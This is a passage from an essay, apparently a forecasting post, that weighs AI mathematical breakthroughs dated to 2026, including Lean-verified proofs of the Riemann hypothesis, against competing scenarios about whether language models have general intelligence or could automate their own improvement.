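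But an event can be compatible with every scenario and still be more likely in some of them. LLMs would presumably master mathematics sooner if they had general intelligence or could automate their own improvement. Suppose the events of 2026 were three times as likely in each of the first three scenarios as in the last. Ruthenis's probabilities for the four scenarios would then become about 11%, 21%, 11% and 57%. The last scenario would remain more likely than not unless the factor was above four.

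Ruthenis had made bolder predictions earlier, in *A Bear Case* (March 2025). It predicted that longer chains of reasoning probably wouldn't lead to AI solving mathematics, and said that if they did, that "might invalidate the rest of my predictions". It also predicted that reinforcement learning wouldn't carry over well to work that is hard to check, and that reports of AI innovation would turn out to be misleading or cherry-picked.

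Readers of that essay argued about the observations that Ruthenis said would change this view, which included an AI finishing Pokémon on its first attempt. One complained that the list amounted to waiting until general AI had arrived. Another replied that people have often named a task, such as chess, as a test of general intelligence and then seen a narrow program do it. According to Planned Obsolescence, Claude Opus 4.7 finished one Pokémon game in May 2026 after months of play. Claude Fable 5 finished another much more quickly a month later. Few people took these results as proof of general intelligence, which suggests that the second reader was right that a single task settles little.

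### The mathematics of 2026

In July 2025 the mathematician Daniel Litt asked whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, was clearly on the horizon and answered "Obviously not" (quoted in Willison, 2025). He listed long-term planning, consistency and a lack of training data among the likely obstacles to AI research in mathematics.

The first historically significant AI proof came ten months later, in May 2026, when an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Timothy Gowers, a leading mathematician, judged that no earlier AI proof had come close to the standard of a top journal, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*. By July, a counterexample found with Claude Fable had shown that the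 Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao noted that people can check the counterexample very quickly, but a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it.

Claude then tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis and failed. The hypothesis is that certain numbers, called zeros, all lie on one line, and Claude proved that at least 67.2% of them do. Scientific American reports that Claude tried 650 ideas that didn't work and delegated the checking to 60 other Claude agents. The number theorist James Maynard said there was "no pathway" from these approaches to the hypothesis. He may well be right, but within three months Claude and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had proved the hypothesis using a different approach.

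Alpöge released the proof on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later, after several independent checkers had accepted it. On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, as Scott Aaronson describes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The problem had been open since the late 1970s and concerns the permanent, a number calculated from a square grid of numbers. VP ≠ VNP means that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size, although the very similar determinant is easy to compute.

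*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, it counts 32 as resolved in the six months to early December 2026, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade, so most of the AI results weren't lucky finds of unusual mathematical objects.

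This was at least a 60-fold increase over the average rate since 1992, but it isn't necessarily the jump that Ruthenis predicted. A problem counts as resolved only when the whole proof is complete, and Schaeffer and colleagues showed that all-or-nothing scoring can make steady improvement look sudden. Smaller successes had also given some warning. In 2025 AI models won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad but couldn't solve the hardest problem, and in July 2026 several systems got full marks. In March 2026 the computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved a problem he had been working on for weeks, and he called this an advance in "creative problem solving" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

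If AI systems had passed a threshold in general intelligence, most fields should also have seen gains at once. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), a review of public data from August, found that the discovery of software security flaws had sped up sharply and the discovery of mathematical results somewhat, but that the discovery of optimisations had not sped up dramatically. Computers can often check optimisations easily, as they can the other two, so ease of checking doesn't explain all of the unevenness. These figures predate the autumn's proofs and leave out anything that companies kept private.

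Yudkowsky draws a more worrying conclusion in a statement quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Until November, one could suspect that AI was solving famous problems that happened to suit it. But for decades people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign, and a week before the proof, forecasters still expected a solution in 2035. Yudkowsky expects the same methods to make AI very good at anything it can definitely test, including ways to improve AI. That would be enough for a sleepwalking singularity, so the proof can be alarming without being evidence of general intelligence.

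### New proofs or new concepts

LLMs can now do research mathematics, but they might be proving theorems without inventing concepts. Ruthenis thought that inventing something like information theory was a different kind of task from proving a given statement. Another sceptic, in an online discussion, suggested checking whether mathematicians begin to take concepts from LLMs' reasoning and build further theory with them, which the sceptic would find surprising.

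Experts who have read the AI proofs have mostly found familiar ideas in new combinations. An amateur used ChatGPT to solve a 60-year-old Erdős problem. Tao explained that everyone who had previously worked on it began with the same standard moves. The model instead used a formula that was well known in nearby areas, according to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*. The unit-distance result used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics, and Quanta Magazine reports that people substantially improved on it within weeks. In September, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, with considerable help from AI, proved that solutions to several equations for fluids can break down. Tao (2026) called this a remarkable extension of an approach that two other mathematicians had developed.

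The best-studied example is OpenAI's October proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that the proof revealed hidden connections between old concepts. Mathematicians had long expected that any proof would need new ones. Alexander Dunn, whose techniques the proof used, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

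This closely matches what Ruthenis predicted. But it also shows that experts can overestimate how often a problem requires a new concept. Much of the best human mathematics connects old ideas, so the lack of new concepts doesn't distinguish these models from most mathematicians.

The models can also produce results that contradict published work. In another case, AI found an object that couldn't exist according to an influential 1996 paper. Mathematicians now think the paper was wrong, and one of them told Quanta Magazine he expects people to generalise the construction. If they do, an AI result will have started a new line of research, which would come close to passing the sceptic's test.

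The proof of the full Riemann hypothesis is harder to assess. In a letter that Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge describes starting from two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, one of them new, and guiding Claude to a similar situation in the real problem. After that, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The argument is based on Sergei Stepanov's proof of a related result, which depends on how many times a function is zero at the same point. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of this. Claude proposed imitating it using a chain of "theta lifts", which convert one kind of highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over numbers up to X, the chain would have √X links, or 1,000 links if X is a million. Alpöge expected this suggestion to astonish other mathematicians. The suggestion seems to be more than retrieval, but a surprising use of theta lifts isn't yet a new concept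 that others have taken up.

People can't settle the matter just by reading the proof. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Kevin Buzzard, an expert on Lean, said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*). A readable version might not settle it either. Torres describes research showing that the Lean proof of OpenAI's September result on fluids doesn't correspond to the written one. So someone looking for concepts in a written proof may be studying a different argument from the one the computer checked.

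The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof has to give people insight, and that the AI proofs haven't done so. This is a reasonable view of what mathematics is for, but it doesn't settle whether current AI systems are past the threshold in general intelligence, because Claude could have formed a useful concept that no person has yet recognised.

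Tao (2026) warned in early September that an AI solution to a famous problem could spoil it as a source of further advances. Such problems are valuable partly because people develop new theories while trying to solve them. If AI keeps solving them without producing new theories, that will be good evidence for Ruthenis's distinction between proving and inventing as separate abilities.

Byrnes sees a slightly different limit to LLMs. In early 2026 he allowed that an LLM might come up with a concept such as schemes, which underlie modern algebraic geometry, if mathematicians were already on the verge of it. He doubted that it could then explore the concept for months and build others on it, because it would have to keep everything it learned in its context window rather than in its parameters.

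The Riemann proof is partial evidence against this. The timeline in Alpöge's letter runs for six weeks, from 6 October to 16 November, and 17 million lines are almost certainly more than Claude could read at once, so it must have built on earlier results that were no longer in its context. But Lean rejected invalid steps, which removed the danger that most concerns Byrnes, that an LLM will lock in its mistakes and build on them. An expert also guided Claude. So LLMs can apparently accumulate knowledge when a program filters out their errors, but most fields have no such program.

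### Failures on easy questions

*Humanity's First Exam* (2026), by Kelly and colleagues at Google, tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. The questions were developed from ones that some AI model had got wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Those five models' average fell to 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of each question.

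If a model failed the same 3% of questions every time, its consistency score would still be about 97%. The drop to 86% means that the models got at least a tenth of the questions right on some tries and wrong on others. Unreliability could explain this, since a model with a 97% chance of success on each of five independent tries has an 86% chance of succeeding on all five. But if models always solve the original question and fail only when a detail is changed, Ruthenis's account of learned templates would explain the errors better. Distinguishing the two explanations requires separate scores for repeated tries at the same question and for altered versions of it.

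Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with those questions than with text. A person with poor eyesight doesn't lack general intelligence, so these errors are weak evidence that the models lack a planner. The questions also came from a search for weaknesses, so such failures are presumably rarer in ordinary use. Ruthenis was right that models would keep failing at easy questions, but these failures now look less like a fundamental barrier.

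The gaps are larger on longer tasks. In August, Planned Obsolescence couldn't establish whether any AI had organised a birthday party for about 20 children, although AI seemed able to do every part of the job. In the card game *Slay the Spire 2*, agents using software built specially for the game won six out of ten runs at the basic difficulty, but none of 21 runs two levels higher. Even a good planner would win less often as the difficulty rises, but such a steep fall suggests that these agents had learned little that carried over to the harder level.

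OpenAI's October results show both independence and unreliability. According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the company gave its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, and announced 377 results, fewer than one for every ten problems. This is an extraordinary record for unsolved mathematics, but people could use the model's output only because they had ways to identify the successes, as Ruthenis expected of systems that keep trying until something passes a test.

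### Whether knowledge can make up for weak intelligence

Dwarkesh Patel shortened his forecast for superintelligence in November 2026, largely because of AI's rapid progress in mathematics. Earlier that year he would have said it was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He grants that AI has shown little sign of inventing new fields, so his revised forecast doesn't depend on LLMs having general intelligence in Ruthenis's sense.

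A participant in a 2026 online discussion defended this position more fully, arguing that LLMs have quite weak fluid intelligence but can make up for much of it with knowledge. The participant said that most jobs are largely a matter of applying existing knowledge, and that even geniuses spend most of their time on routine work. AI could therefore automate almost all labour while a few people supplied the remaining insights. Those people would have large numbers of AI engineers to run experiments. Because recent progress in AI has come mostly from tinkering and scale, they might soon find a mechanism for fluid intelligence as well.

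The sceptic in this exchange thought that LLMs were less useful than this picture assumes, that ordinary work used more general intelligence, and that breakthroughs such as the universal computer didn't come from tinkering. The 2026 results support the first participant on mathematics, where knowledge and persistence were enough to solve problems that experts thought required new concepts. They are much weaker evidence about management or choosing research directions, where nobody has an equivalent of Lean for checking the work.

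If knowledge makes up for most of the weakness, Ruthenis's threshold matters less for what LLMs can do, but it could still matter for takeoff. As the first participant pointed out, AI agents might acquire every part of a superhuman system except one, while companies build enormous data centres to run them. Supplying the last part could then set off a very fast takeoff. That would be a larger version of the agency overhang Ruthenis described, though the gains would come mainly in work that agents still did badly.

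### Telling the scenarios apart

The scenarios lead to different expectations about future models:

| Scenario | Easy failures | Wholly unfamiliar domains | AI research without people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already awake | Fade gradually | Improve with each model | Improves steadily |
| Impending awakening | Persist, then stop together | Stay poor, then improve suddenly | Improves steadily, then suddenly |
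| Sleepwalking singularity | Persist | Stay poor | Succeeds at whatever is easy to measure |
| Dead to the world | Persist | Stay poor | Stalls |

The most direct test would use a domain that no model has seen. Byrnes suggests a complicated programming language, based on unusual principles, that someone develops over a year and never puts online. He guesses that its inventor would use it better than Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. For a fairer comparison, researchers could give the manual to both an AI and a skilled programmer who had never seen the language, then score only their first attempts. That would closely test Ruthenis's definition, under which general intelligence should work without trial and error. Researchers would need a new language for each generation of models, since developers might otherwise train on the old one.

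As mathematicians study the Riemann proof, it will provide evidence about whether LLMs can form new concepts. If mathematicians name new objects from the proof and use them elsewhere, it will be hard to maintain that LLMs only combine existing ideas. This could take years. Developers could get an answer sooner by training a model only on text from before 1948, when Claude Shannon published information theory, and then giving it the engineering problems that led to the theory. They would have to exclude all later text, and the model might fail simply because it had read too little.

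It is harder to tell whether LLMs can automate their own improvement. METR's finding that AI has sped up research at Anthropic doesn't settle this, because Ruthenis allowed that LLMs which were dead to the world could still speed up research a great deal by doing mathematics, searching the literature and writing software. Automation would require progress to continue after people stop choosing the directions and correcting the agents. To test this, a company could give a team of agents and a team of researchers the same chips for three months and have each try to improve a small model, with nobody helping the agents. If the agents kept pace with the researchers on every measured goal but still did badly with unfamiliar programming languages, the main worry would be a sleepwalking singularity.
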